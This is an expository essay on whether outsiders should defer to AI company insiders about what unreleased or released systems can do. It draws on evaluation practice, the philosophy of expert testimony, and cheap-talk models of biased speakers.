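# Should outsiders defer to insiders about what an AI system can really do?

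## What insiders know that outsiders do not

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. They usually finish a system some time before the public can use it, and they never release some systems. Until release, only the company's staff and the people it gives access to can run the system, read the records of what it did and watch it fail. Many other people still have to decide what to believe about it, such as an official writing rules for it, an investor valuing the company, or a journalist reporting a claim that it does a skilled engineer's work.

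An *insider* is someone with access to a system that the public lacks, such as a developer's employee. An *outsider* has to judge the system without that access. To *defer* is to adopt another person's judgement in place of one's own, rather than count it as one piece of evidence. Whether outsiders should defer to insiders is hard to answer because the people who know a system well tend not to be independent of its developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company may base its statements on inside access but lacks the credibility of a party with no stake, and that outside assessors who have no stake often lack the access.

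### What each side can see

Insiders' private knowledge falls under roughly six heads.

- Unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI hold models "far more powerful" than their public ones, according to the sources of Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*; some of the staff who work with them share the fear in that title.
- Failed runs. In late 2024 the press reported that several companies had trained larger models and not released them. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, believed the reports but could only list possible reasons: technical trouble, a disappointing model, or a long effort to squeeze more out of it. The staff knew which.
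- Logs. These record what a model did on each attempt, including the attempts that went wrong. Companies also monitor how their own employees use a model. When Anthropic published a report on how far AI was automating its research, it relied on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey, as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, pointed out in a review.
- Training details. A high score means less if the model practised on similar problems. To know whether a skill carries over to new tasks, one has to know what the model trained on, and outsiders do not have that information, as a participant in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* remarked.
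- Effort and cost. An insider can find out whether a striking result took one attempt or a thousand, and what the computing time cost.
- Human help. Someone may have broken the problem into steps, picked the best of many answers or corrected the model halfway. The finished result rarely shows it.

Insiders know how a company runs a system as well as what the system can do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) groups what developers should disclose about the models they use internally into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

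Being an insider is a matter of degree. Companies restrict information internally, and an employee of one company has to wait for news of the others, as outsiders do. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive. There may also be less to know than outsiders imagine. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies may not test internal systems as systematically as the ones they release, so staff learn what a system can do, and how it fails, by using it.

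Outsiders can try a company's released products, but for everything else they depend on what the company says, shows or publishes. Most outside assessment relies on these public materials, and Brundage and colleagues complain that they rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Outsiders can also download and test open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. Testing them gives an outsider a fair idea of what the best models could do a few months ago, but it can't show how a particular closed system behaves.

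A few outsiders get partial access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The team saw performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. However, it did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

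### Capability and readiness

Much disagreement about AI comes from confusing capability with readiness. *Capability* is what a system can do under good conditions, at least some of the time. *Readiness* is whether it does a given job reliably, safely and cheaply enough to be used for it. Narayanan and colleagues give the example of a food delivery app that works 80% of the time. The app can deliver dinner, but if a household ordered every Friday, about ten orders a year would fail, and nobody would keep using the app.

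One success can show that an AI system has a capability, but whether the system is ready for use also depends on how often it fails and on which tasks. TinyFish, a software vendor, cites an older case from τ-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o completed over 60% of the tasks on a single run, but under 25% when it had to succeed on eight runs of the same task. If the agent had had an independent 60% chance of success on each run, it would have succeeded on all eight less than 2% of the time (0.6 to the eighth power is about 0.017). A result well above that would mean that the agent reliably completed some tasks and almost always failed others. A buyer would want to know which tasks were in each group, and the logs record this.

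METR calculates a model's "time horizons" by fitting a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a task takes a human. The headline figure is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time, and a second figure is the length for 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the second figure is always much shorter and is more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. A company can therefore truthfully quote the longer horizon and still give customers the wrong idea about what to delegate.

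### Elicitation, checkpoints and names

How capable a model appears depends on how it is tested. *Elicitation* means getting a model's best performance out of it, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training, and some testers do more of it than others. An agent also needs a *scaffold*, the software that operates the model and gives it tools. Epoch AI found that on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, changing only the scaffold shifts the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. The interface used to connect to the model also affects scores. The developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own interface and a standard one. The test machine's memory may matter too, and engineers at Anthropic ran one coding benchmark under six resource settings to measure the effect.

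When an outsider fails to get a model to do something, the reason may be that they have had it for only a week and cannot train it further. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, and insiders can often fairly say that the outsider is not using it properly. But if good results depend on skill and resources, insiders' own results are also weaker evidence that the model is ready for use. A score that took the developer's best engineers and a very large computing budget is a poor guide to what a hospital or a tax office will get on an ordinary day.

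Testers may also be using different models without realising it. Companies save many versions of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training and often keep training after release, so the version tested may differ from the one on sale. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen warns that this may be true of the checkpoints outside evaluators receive before a launch.

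Product names don't show which version of a model is in use. As Chan explains in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, "GPT-4" is the name of a family of models. It includes an early version, the version that OpenAI released in March 2023 (gpt-4-0314) and the later "Turbo" versions. The later versions beat the earlier ones on almost any standard test. Sometimes a company instead swaps in a weaker model that costs less to run.

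Chan's main example shows how two honest testers can then disagree. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus, it reported 86.8% against GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, and 84.9% against 67% on a coding test. The GPT-4 figures were OpenAI's own, from the March 2023 release. By then, however, OpenAI was offering GPT-4 Turbo, which researchers at Microsoft had tested. On their numbers GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the tests that both had taken. Anthropic had not invented anything, and neither had Microsoft. Someone who asked whether Claude 3 Opus was better than "GPT-4" could get either answer, depending on which GPT-4 the tester meant. (Chan, who had used all of them, thought Opus slightly better.)

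An insider can look up which checkpoint, scaffold and settings produced a number. An outsider often has only the name.

### The argument from privileged access

These facts support a simple argument for deference:

1. Whether an AI system is ready for a job depends on private facts, such as how often it fails and what each success costs.
2. Only insiders have those facts.
3. People who have more of the relevant facts judge better.
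4. Therefore outsiders should adopt the insiders' judgement.

The counter-argument starts from the same access and asks where it comes from:

1. Insiders owe their access to the company that built the system, and the company gains when outsiders think well of it.
2. The same company chooses which private facts outsiders see.
3. An outsider who sees only what an interested party has chosen to show cannot tell whether the rest would change the picture.
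4. Therefore outsiders should count the insiders' judgement as evidence, and should not adopt it as their own.

The arguments for and against deference conflict less than they seem to. The premises for deference concern what insiders *think*, but an outsider hears only what they *say*. The argument for deference therefore also needs the premise that the two match, which the counter-argument disputes. A recent case shows that they can differ without anyone lying. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, called it more likely too high than too low, and added that a figure above two was plausible. The public wording was compatible with all of this but sounded much more certain.

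The first premise in the argument for deference is fairly safe for readiness but weaker for capability, because a mathematician can check an unreleased model's proof without knowing anything about the model.

People dispute the second premise, mostly because they disagree about how much private information insiders have. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asserted that companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can and cannot do. Narayanan and colleagues replied to this sort of claim that whistleblowers had new information about company procedures but, like everyone else, were mostly speculating about the safety of the models. They put the insiders' lead at a few months at most. In 2026, Buck guessed that inside information was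 worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, but also recalled that OpenAI had finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before release and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months.

Narayanan and colleagues were arguing against deference to *forecasts*. A lead of a few months matters little in a three-year forecast, but it can be decisive for a claim about a current system that no outsider has used. The lead may also be growing. Buck expected it to shrink under competition and then perhaps to widen once AI sped up a leading company's own research. METR's team estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and at that pace outsiders miss twice as much progress during the same delay. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects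 the delay itself to lengthen, because a release takes work that a company racing ahead would rather put into its next model. Researchers seem to agree. Of 20 who gave a clear answer in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release.

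The third premise is plausible as a general rule, but insiders do misjudge their own evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and coarsely worded. In November, after seeing the company's private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So two parties with much of the same evidence reached different verdicts. This only partly undermines the premise, because METR needed the private data to dispute the point as well as it did.

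The counter-argument has weaknesses. Companies do not fully control what gets out, because employees leak information and California's SB 53 requires developers to report to a state office on the risks of models they use internally. Companies may also have good reasons for secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative, and said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but readers cannot check it without seeing the redacted evidence.

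How much weight each premise bears depends on what the outsider has been given to go on. The evidence comes in six main kinds, running roughly from those the company controls most to those it controls least:

1. Statements by the company's leaders and staff, on the record or through journalists.
2. Test scores and other results that the company chooses to publish.
3. Demonstrations, live or recorded.
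4. Reports by analysts, investors and reviewers whom the company has invited.
5. Evaluations by outside bodies such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, whose value depends on what the evaluator could test and on who controlled what it published.
6. Results that anyone can check, together with the record of what the same people said before.

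## When it is rational to defer to an expert

Before weighing any of this evidence, an outsider needs to know when it makes sense to rely on someone else's judgement at all. The question is old. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces it to Plato, whose Socrates wondered whether an ordinary man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Philosophers have since worked on it mostly with doctors, scientists and expert witnesses in mind, and their work suggests five questions to ask about an insider's claim:

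1. Can the outsider settle the matter without the insider?
2. What signs are there that this insider deserves trust?
3. Does the claim report something she saw, or a conclusion she drew from it?
4. How far should the outsider's opinion move towards hers?
5. Does she say what she thinks?

### Depending on other people's knowledge

Outsiders usually need to defer to experts, except when they can check a result directly, as with a mathematical proof. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in papers from 1985 and 1991 that a layperson relies on an expert blindly, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons, is in no position to assess them, and can check one expert only by asking another. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, quotes Hardwig's description of deference as "passively and uncritically accepting what we are given to believe". Hardwig did not think such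 trust was a mistake. Scientists trust each other in the same way, because some results in physics and mathematics rest on so much work that no single person knows all the reasons for believing them.

People inside AI companies depend on each other in the same way. An employee who talks about a model in public may not have run the tests herself, in which case she is passing on what her colleagues told her.

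Few philosophers now accept that trust in experts has to be blind. Goldman replies that someone who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think that those reasons are good. Ward adds that if people can check experts only through other experts, they should trust experts less. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* explains that recent work has dropped Hardwig's claim that laypeople believe experts without evidence, because a reliable person's statement is itself evidence for what it says. An outsider can therefore rationally rely on an insider without seeing the logs, but needs some reason to think the insider is reliable.

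### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and knows too little about the subject to tell who is right. He lists five things the novice could look at: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, third parties' appraisals of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Some of these work much better than others for judging AI insiders.

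Goldman calls a statement in an expert's argument *esoteric* if a novice cannot assess it and *exoteric* if the novice can. Some esoteric statements are too technical for the novice to follow. Others are easy to understand but impossible for the novice to check, and much of what AI insiders say is like this. Anyone can understand "it finished 38 of the 40 tasks", but only people with the logs can confirm it. Outsiders can still check whether a conclusion follows from the results an insider reports, and outside researchers may be as good at this as the company's staff. METR did this in May 2026 when it found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion Anthropic drew.

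Goldman also thought that a novice could learn from watching experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. He admitted that polished speakers can mislead. Grundmann, in *Experts*, doubts that debating performance deserves much weight, since a quack may do as well as a competent expert, or better. Debating performance is an especially poor guide to insiders, because they can answer any objection by saying that the critic has not seen what they have seen. The critic can't tell whether that answer is true or an evasion.

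The agreement of other experts can be worth a lot, but only if they did not simply copy one another. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. A *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an engineer would say a model can do a job if it can, and a 20% chance that she would say so if it can't. Her statement has a likelihood ratio of 4, so an outsider who started at even odds should move to 4 to 1, or 80% confidence. Now a colleague agrees with her. His agreement multiplies the odds by

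P(he agrees | she says so and it is true) ÷ P(he agrees | she says so and it is false)

If he would repeat her claim whether or not it was true, this ratio is 1 and the outsider should stay at 80%. Even if he repeats only four in ten of her claims, his agreement still adds no evidence as long as he is as likely to repeat the false ones as the true ones. But if he ran his own tests and is as reliable as she is, the ratio is 4, the odds rise to 16 to 1, and the outsider should be about 94% confident.

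Employees of one company often see the same internal results and demonstrations, so ten enthusiastic posts on launch day may provide little more evidence than one. Staff at rival companies are more independent, but they don't have access to the model. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, cited by Worsnip, points out that experts usually check each other's work at least a little, so their agreement usually adds something. Agreement from a colleague who tried hard to find a flaw in a result and failed adds a good deal. Worsnip also cites Michael Huemer's argument that when insiders disagree, an outsider should suspend judgement rather than go back to their own opinion, because if the people who know most cannot settle a question, someone who knows less is even less likely to.

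Third parties can appraise an expert through credentials, prizes or ratings. A doctorate and well-cited papers suggest that a researcher reasons well about AI models in general, but not that she has used the model in question or is right about it. Appraisals can also be unreliable. Ward warns that forensic scientists may vouch for each other and appear to agree even though nobody has rigorously tested their field's main assumptions. Grundmann thinks that laypeople can trust science to select competent people if it is open to all positions, has strong competition and keeps its research free of outside motives. Research on an unreleased product does not fully meet these conditions, because few people outside the company can challenge it and the company hopes to sell the result.

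Goldman holds that if one expert has an interest in misleading people and her rival does not, the novice should trust the rival more, other things being equal. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could have arisen without anyone lying, and some of it might exist because companies sponsored studies of the drugs they thought most promising. With AI, interests are easy to find but not much help in choosing whom to believe, because nearly everyone with access to a company's unreleased model depends on that company. That dependence is a reason to discount what all of them say. Critics have incentives too, as Levy (2024) notes in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, crediting the philosopher Guerrero.

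Goldman thinks that track records may be the best of the five sources. Novices can use them because a statement that only experts can check at first (an "esoteric" one) can later become one that anyone can check (an "exoteric" one). In 2001 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on the day itself anyone in the street there will know. If someone is repeatedly right before other people could have known, and the questions had many possible answers, luck is a poor explanation.

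This source suits AI insiders better than it suits most experts, because a launch can let outsiders check within months what an employee said about a model beforehand. It fails if the company never releases the model, or if the claim was too vague to be proved wrong. Even a good record may show less than it seems to. In Levy's example, new brake pads that work well show that a mechanic is good at fitting them, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. Similarly, a released model that writes good code confirms that the company can build such a model, but it does not confirm a claim that the model doubled the output of the company's own engineers.

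### The case for giving up on the problem

Levy thinks that philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice's problem. He agrees that Goldman's five sources are the right ones and that people already use them, but he argues that using them well takes the expertise that novices lack. For instance, judging whether scientists agree too readily requires knowing how much they ought to rely on each other, which varies from field to field. Experts are usually unreliable when they pass judgement on a field other than their own, which philosophers call *epistemic trespassing*, and Levy sees no reason to expect novices to do better.

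Levy thinks people use the five sources to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the leading universities will trust the people they employ, while someone who trusts different institutions can check credentials just as carefully and end up believing the opposite. Climate sceptics have scientists with excellent credentials on their side, and they accuse mainstream scientists of groupthink and chasing grants. Levy would rather change the conditions in which people decide whom to trust. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew the sellers, societies developed trade associations, stock exchanges and other ways of vouching for strangers, and he thinks we now need something similar for knowledge.

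Much of Levy's argument applies to AI. A reader who trusts AI companies will notice a researcher's publications, and one who distrusts them will notice who pays her. But his examples are long-running disputes, such as those over climate change and COVID lockdowns, in which the two sides cannot agree on what would count as success. He concedes that disputes tend not to last when the record is plain and easy to understand, and the record of what a model can do is often plain once the public can use it. His argument is therefore strongest for forecasts and for systems that outsiders cannot use, and much weaker for claims that will soon be tested in public. Some outsiders can also use his remedy. An official may not be able to tell which engineer to believe, but can require companies to disclose results or admit outside testers.

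### Witnesses and analysts

In 2004 the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two reasons for deferring to someone. A *database-expert* deserves deference because she has more evidence, and an *analyst-expert* because she is better at working out what the evidence shows. A good doctor is both. An AI insider's access makes her a database-expert, but it does not make her better at interpreting the evidence.

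In an example of Grundmann's, Max knows no advanced mathematics, but a close friend who is a world-famous mathematician instantly answers any question he asks. Max can therefore answer far more mathematical questions correctly than most people can, but he is not a mathematician. On Grundmann's definition, an expert must have more evidence than most people, reason from it better than they do, and be good enough at it in absolute terms. The last condition excludes the phrenologist Franz Gall, because nobody can judge a personality competently from the shape of a skull. An insider might fail the same condition if her company's internal tests did not measure what she thought they measured.

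Asking a witness what happened is different from asking a specialist to interpret it. Goldman compares the novice to a juror, who did not see the crime but can learn whether a witness was there and whether her eyesight is good. Outsiders can similarly ask whether an insider used this model, and whether she watched the runs herself or heard about them. If the answers are satisfactory, and there is no reason to think her dishonest, it is reasonable to accept her account. But a bystander who saw a car swerve cannot tell the court whether the steering had failed. The court needs an engineer for that, and the engineer need not have been there.

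Many questions about an AI system come in pairs of this sort:

| Questions for a witness | Questions for an analyst |
|---|---|
| How many of the runs succeeded? | Would it succeed as often on a customer's work? |
| Did anyone correct the model halfway? | Could it have finished without help? |
| How much computing time did it use? | Is it cheaper than hiring someone? |

The right expert to defer to may not be an AI specialist. Whether a model can do a tax inspector's job depends partly on what tax inspectors do, so an engineer who knows little about tax is judging a question outside their expertise. Technical experts may also lack authority on questions of value. Worsnip observes that an epidemiologist who knows how a virus spreads has no special authority on how to weigh infections against disruption to a child's education. Likewise, an engineer may know exactly how often a model fails without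 being an authority on how many failures the public should tolerate.

Some insiders are probably the best analysts of their own systems, as well as witnesses to them. AI companies employ many skilled researchers, and people who have watched a long series of models succeed and fail may well have learned to interpret what they see. But access alone does not establish this skill, so an outsider needs separate evidence of it, such as a record of sound predictions. Outside analysts can also catch up if the company shares its data, as METR partly did in November 2026. So an outsider can, without contradiction, accept an insider's observations but reject her conclusion, and ask a better analyst to interpret the observations.

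### Trusting an expert without copying her

Suppose that an outsider has decided that an insider knows better about some question. The simplest way to defer is to copy her *credence*, which is her degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this principle *Reflection*:

P(A | expert's credence in A is x) = x

Here P is the outsider's probability and A is any claim. An outsider who defers, and learns that the insider is 70% confident that a model can do a job, becomes 70% confident too.

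Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues explain in *Deference Done Better* (2021) why experts who doubt their own expertise are a problem for Reflection. Suppose the person with the best-informed opinion about a model is only 70% sure that her opinion is the best informed. An outsider who learns that it is will be 100% sure, and so cannot match her opinion on every question. One popular repair is to adopt the opinion the expert would have if she also learned that she was the expert. But Dorst and colleagues show that this would permit deference to untrustworthy people, such as someone who always gives an 80% probability to whichever of two possibilities is false.

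They propose a principle called *Total Trust*, which is weaker than Reflection but still excludes such people:

E(X | expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

Suppose an outsider is estimating the share of tasks a model completes. If they learn that the insider's estimate is at least 60%, their own should be at least 60%, and if they learn that it is at most 60%, theirs should be too. The same applies to any other quantity and threshold. The outsider does not have to match the insider's exact figure.

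Dorst and colleagues prove that someone who totally trusts an expert on every question would always be willing to let her decide for them, using her probabilities and their own goals. They would also expect her estimates to be more accurate than their own by every reasonable measure. Most deference is narrower. People trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Total Trust can likewise be limited to a single question, and it can then hold without Reflection even if the expert has no doubts about her expertise.

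Here is an example, with probabilities borrowed from Dorst and colleagues. A hospital is considering an AI system to handle its bookings. An engineer who has tested the system will give her honest probability that it is ready. The hospital thinks that four cases are equally likely:

| Case | Is the system ready? | Engineer's probability that it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.6 |
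| 3 | No | 0.6 |
| 4 | No | 0 |

The hospital's probability is 0.5 before it hears from her. If she answers 0.6, the true case must be 2 or 3, so the hospital should stay at 0.5. She is slightly overconfident, so copying her number would be a mistake. But Total Trust still holds. If her probability is at least 0.6, the true case is 1, 2 or 3, and the hospital's probability should be two thirds. If hers is at most 0.6, the hospital's should be one third.

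Suppose that buying the system will gain the hospital £100,000 if it is ready and cost £120,000 if it is not. At its own probability of 0.5, the hospital expects to lose £10,000 by buying, so it would not buy and would gain nothing. If it lets the engineer decide, she will buy in cases 1, 2 and 3, because at 0.6 she expects a gain of £12,000. The average gain over the four cases is £20,000. The hospital should therefore prefer her decision to the one it would make without her, even though it should not adopt her 0.6. It would do better still to hear her number and then decide for itself, because it would then buy only in case 1, for an average gain of £25,000.

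All this assumes that the engineer decides with the hospital's interests in mind. If she earned a commission and bought the system in all four cases, the hospital would lose £10,000 on average, just as if it had bought without asking her.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers also disagree about what outsiders should do with the reasons they already have. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief *pre-empts* those reasons, meaning that it replaces them rather than adding to them. She adapts this from Joseph Raz's account of practical authority, the kind that tells people what to do. The main argument for pre-emption is based on error rates. Suppose that an insider answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an outsider 60%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 42% of the questions, and the insider will be right in six of every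 seven disagreements. Unless the outsider can tell which disagreements they are right about, they will make more mistakes by sometimes trusting their own answer than by always following the insider.

Defenders of the *total-evidence view* reply that an expert's word, however weighty, is one piece of evidence, and that people should consider it together with everything else they know. Worsnip thinks Lackey's objection about absurd advice is perhaps the most forceful. In a standard example, a doctor who has always been right tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the doctor's word replaced all the patient's own reasons, the patient would seem to have no way to notice the mistake.

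Ward objects that Zagzebski overlooks degrees of belief. An expert's answer may be more likely to be right than a layperson's guess but still too uncertain to act on. He cites an English murder case, *R v Dallagher*, in which a supposed expert on ear prints told the jury he was "absolutely convinced" that the defendant's ear had left a mark on the victim's window. The judge told the jurors they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. But ear-print analysis was so undeveloped that they had no good basis for sharing the expert's certainty. The appeal court ordered a retrial, and the prosecution collapsed when DNA from the mark turned out not to be Dallagher's.

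Ward also notes that Zagzebski's case for deference rests partly on personal trust and admiration, whereas a court has to justify its verdict with reasons that anyone could accept. Officials who regulate AI are in much the same position, so admiring an engineer would not be enough to justify deferring to them.

Much of this dispute goes away if deference comes in degrees. Let w be the outsider's probability that the insider is the better judge of a particular claim. Then:

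new credence = w × insider's credence + (1 − w) × outsider's old credence

Suppose the insider is 90% confident and the outsider was 40% confident. If the outsider gives the insider's opinion a weight w of 0.95, they should move to 87.5%. If w is 0.6, they should move only to 70%. At w = 1 their old opinion no longer counts, which is what Zagzebski recommends. Nobody should be certain who the better judge is, so the total-evidence view is strictly correct. In practice the two views give almost the same answer when the insider's advantage is obvious, as it is on how many runs succeeded. They differ more when the advantage is doubtful, as it often is on whether a system is ready for a particular job.

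Degrees of deference also help with the case of the pills. The patient may have been 99% sure that the doctor knew best, but is even surer that 4,000 pills an hour would be harmful, and so should conclude that the doctor is not the better judge this time. Outsiders should be careful about reasoning this way about AI, because their sense of what is absurd comes from systems they have used, which may be well behind the one the insider is describing. Worsnip points out that scientific truths can be very counter-intuitive, and an outsider who lowers w whenever an insider's claim is surprising will never learn anything surprising from insiders.

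The formula does not work if the outsider has relevant evidence that the insider lacks. The hospital, for example, knows how its patients make bookings. Ideally it would show the engineer its records and ask her again. If it can't, it has to estimate what she would think if she had seen them, which is hard without her skill. The opposite mistake is to count evidence twice. If the engineer's confidence already accounts for a published test score, the hospital should not raise its own confidence above hers because of the same score.

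### What an insider thinks and what she says

The argument from privileged access depended on the premise that insiders say what they think. Reflection, Total Trust and the weighted formula depend on it too, because all three start from what the expert *believes*. The philosophers can reasonably take that premise for granted, since they want to know how one person's opinion should affect another's, but an outsider cannot. As Worsnip remarks, people publicly regarded as experts may be biased, and some may deliberately lie.

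Suppose the engineer in the hospital example has exactly the same beliefs as before, but tells customers she is certain whenever she thinks the system is more likely than not to be ready. The hospital will now hear "certain" in cases 1, 2 and 3, so its probability on hearing it should be two thirds. If she would say "certain" in all four cases, the hospital learns nothing from her statement and should stay at one half. She knows as much as she did before, and the hospital has no less reason to respect her judgement, but it cannot work out what that judgement is from what she says.

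An outsider therefore has to work out P(A | the expert says x), but the principles give at most P(A | the expert believes x). To get the first from the second, the outsider needs some idea of what the expert would have said if she had believed something else, and that depends a good deal on what she stands to gain from being believed.

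## Working out what the speaker gains from being believed

Philosophers who study testimony often start with a stranger giving directions. She gains nothing by lying, so believing her is reasonable unless something seems wrong. *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, by Guerrero, argues that much of what people learn from others is different. Doctors, mechanics and politicians know more than their listeners, both sides know it, and the speaker may want something the listener does not. An insider describing her company's unreleased model is in the same position.

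### The problem of the interested expert

Guerrero thinks that in these situations nobody should accept a statement without looking into who made it and why. Suppose an engineer tells a customer that a model is ready, and it is. Another engineer earning the same commission might have said the same about a model that was not ready, and the customer could not have told the difference. On a common philosophical view, the customer does not *know* that the model is ready, even though the belief is true, because it could so easily have been wrong.

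Listeners may need to find out whether the speaker is an expert, whether she is more expert than someone who disagrees, whether she is sincere, and whether this particular statement is likely to be accurate. Guerrero treats these as separate questions because evidence for one may be useless for another. A doctorate, for example, is some evidence of expertise but almost none of sincerity.

A later paper, *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries* (Guerrero 2021), describes the dilemma this creates. Ignoring interested experts wastes their knowledge, but listening to them may let in their bias. The problem is worst when everyone with the relevant knowledge has an interest and all the interests point the same way. Guerrero distinguishes *narrow* interests, in the wealth or health of oneself, family and friends, from *broad* interests, in what would be good for other people.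 He would keep people with a narrow interest in the verdict off a jury, but would let a survivor of sexual assault who campaigns on the issue serve in an assault case. She wants guilty people held to account, which gives her no reason to convict an innocent man, and she may understand victims' behavior better than other jurors do.

By this reasoning, there is more reason to discount an engineer's claims if she owns shares in her company than if she fears that AI will kill everyone. But broad interests can distort testimony too. Someone who wants all AI development to stop may welcome alarm about any model, even a harmless one.

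Guerrero considers remedies that overlap with Goldman's five sources, and finds that none is enough. Track records help most when they cover honesty as well as success, for example by showing whether an expert has refused to release data or kept repeating a refuted claim. Nobody has compiled such records for most experts, so Guerrero proposes a public database, run by a neutral body, from which courts and journalists could pick experts at random. He concedes that this would help less in a field where all the experts share a bias.

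Another remedy is to make the expert share the listener's risk. Guerrero recalls the officials who oversaw China Southern Airlines' preparations for the "millennium bug" and were on a plane as the year 2000 began. Similarly, an AI company could agree to be paid only for tasks its system completes, so the customer would have less need to ask whether the company was sincere. But the pay has to be tied to the right target, since executives whose pay depends on the share price have sometimes committed fraud to raise it.

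### How much a biased speaker can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's. Economists call this communication *cheap talk*, because the speaker gives up nothing to make a statement and suffers no penalty if it is false.

Suppose a model can handle some share t of a customer's work, and t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The company knows t, but the customer must choose a share x to hand over without knowing it. The customer wants x to equal t and loses (x − t)² if it doesn't. The company wants x to equal t + b and loses (x − t − b)². Here b measures the company's bias, and both sides know it.

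Suppose b is 0.1 and the true share is 0.5. If the customer believed exact figures, the company would say 0.6. A customer who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the company would say 0.7, and so on. The customer therefore cannot trust any exact figure.

A vaguer statement can still be believable. Suppose the company says only whether t is below or above some cut-off c. The customer then acts on the middle of the range, which is c/2 or (1 + c)/2. For the company to have no reason to lie on either side of the cut-off, it must be indifferent between the two actions when t is exactly c. Its preferred action, c + b, must then lie halfway between them:

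c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The customer hands over 15% of the work on hearing "below 0.3" and 65% on hearing "above 0.3". If the true share is 0.29, the company wants the customer to hand over 39%. That is slightly closer to 15% than to 65%, so the company truthfully says "below 0.3".

Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, gives a general formula for the number of messages that a listener can believe. It produces these results:

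| Bias (b) | The most informative set of believable messages |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | "Below 0.13", "0.13 to 0.47", "above 0.47" |
| 0.1 | "Below 0.3", "above 0.3" |
| 0.2 | "Below 0.1", "above 0.1" |
| 0.25 or more | None |

As the bias grows, the favourable message covers a wider range, so the customer learns less from it. If the company can convey anything at all, the customer learns the most from its least favourable message, which covers the narrowest range. This is why an admission against the speaker's interest deserves more weight than a boast. Jiang cites a study which found that stock analysts, some of whom may have a reason to talk up a share, could convey bad news credibly but not good news.

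Even so, a biased speaker can be well worth hearing. At b = 0.1, the two messages cut the customer's average squared error by 63%, from 0.083 to 0.031. The company also loses from being vague. If it could commit to reporting the exact figure truthfully, its average loss would fall from 0.041 to 0.01. An honest company therefore has a selfish reason to want outside testers or penalties for lying.

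The model assumes that what the speaker wants depends on the truth. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, notes that talk is uninformative if the speaker always wants the same action, as a salesman who always wants the sale might. Comparisons may still be informative in that case. In one of his examples, a seller who earns the same from two products truthfully says which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from a half to two thirds. So if a company charges the same for two of its models, its advice on which one writes better code is more credible than its assurance that both are excellent.

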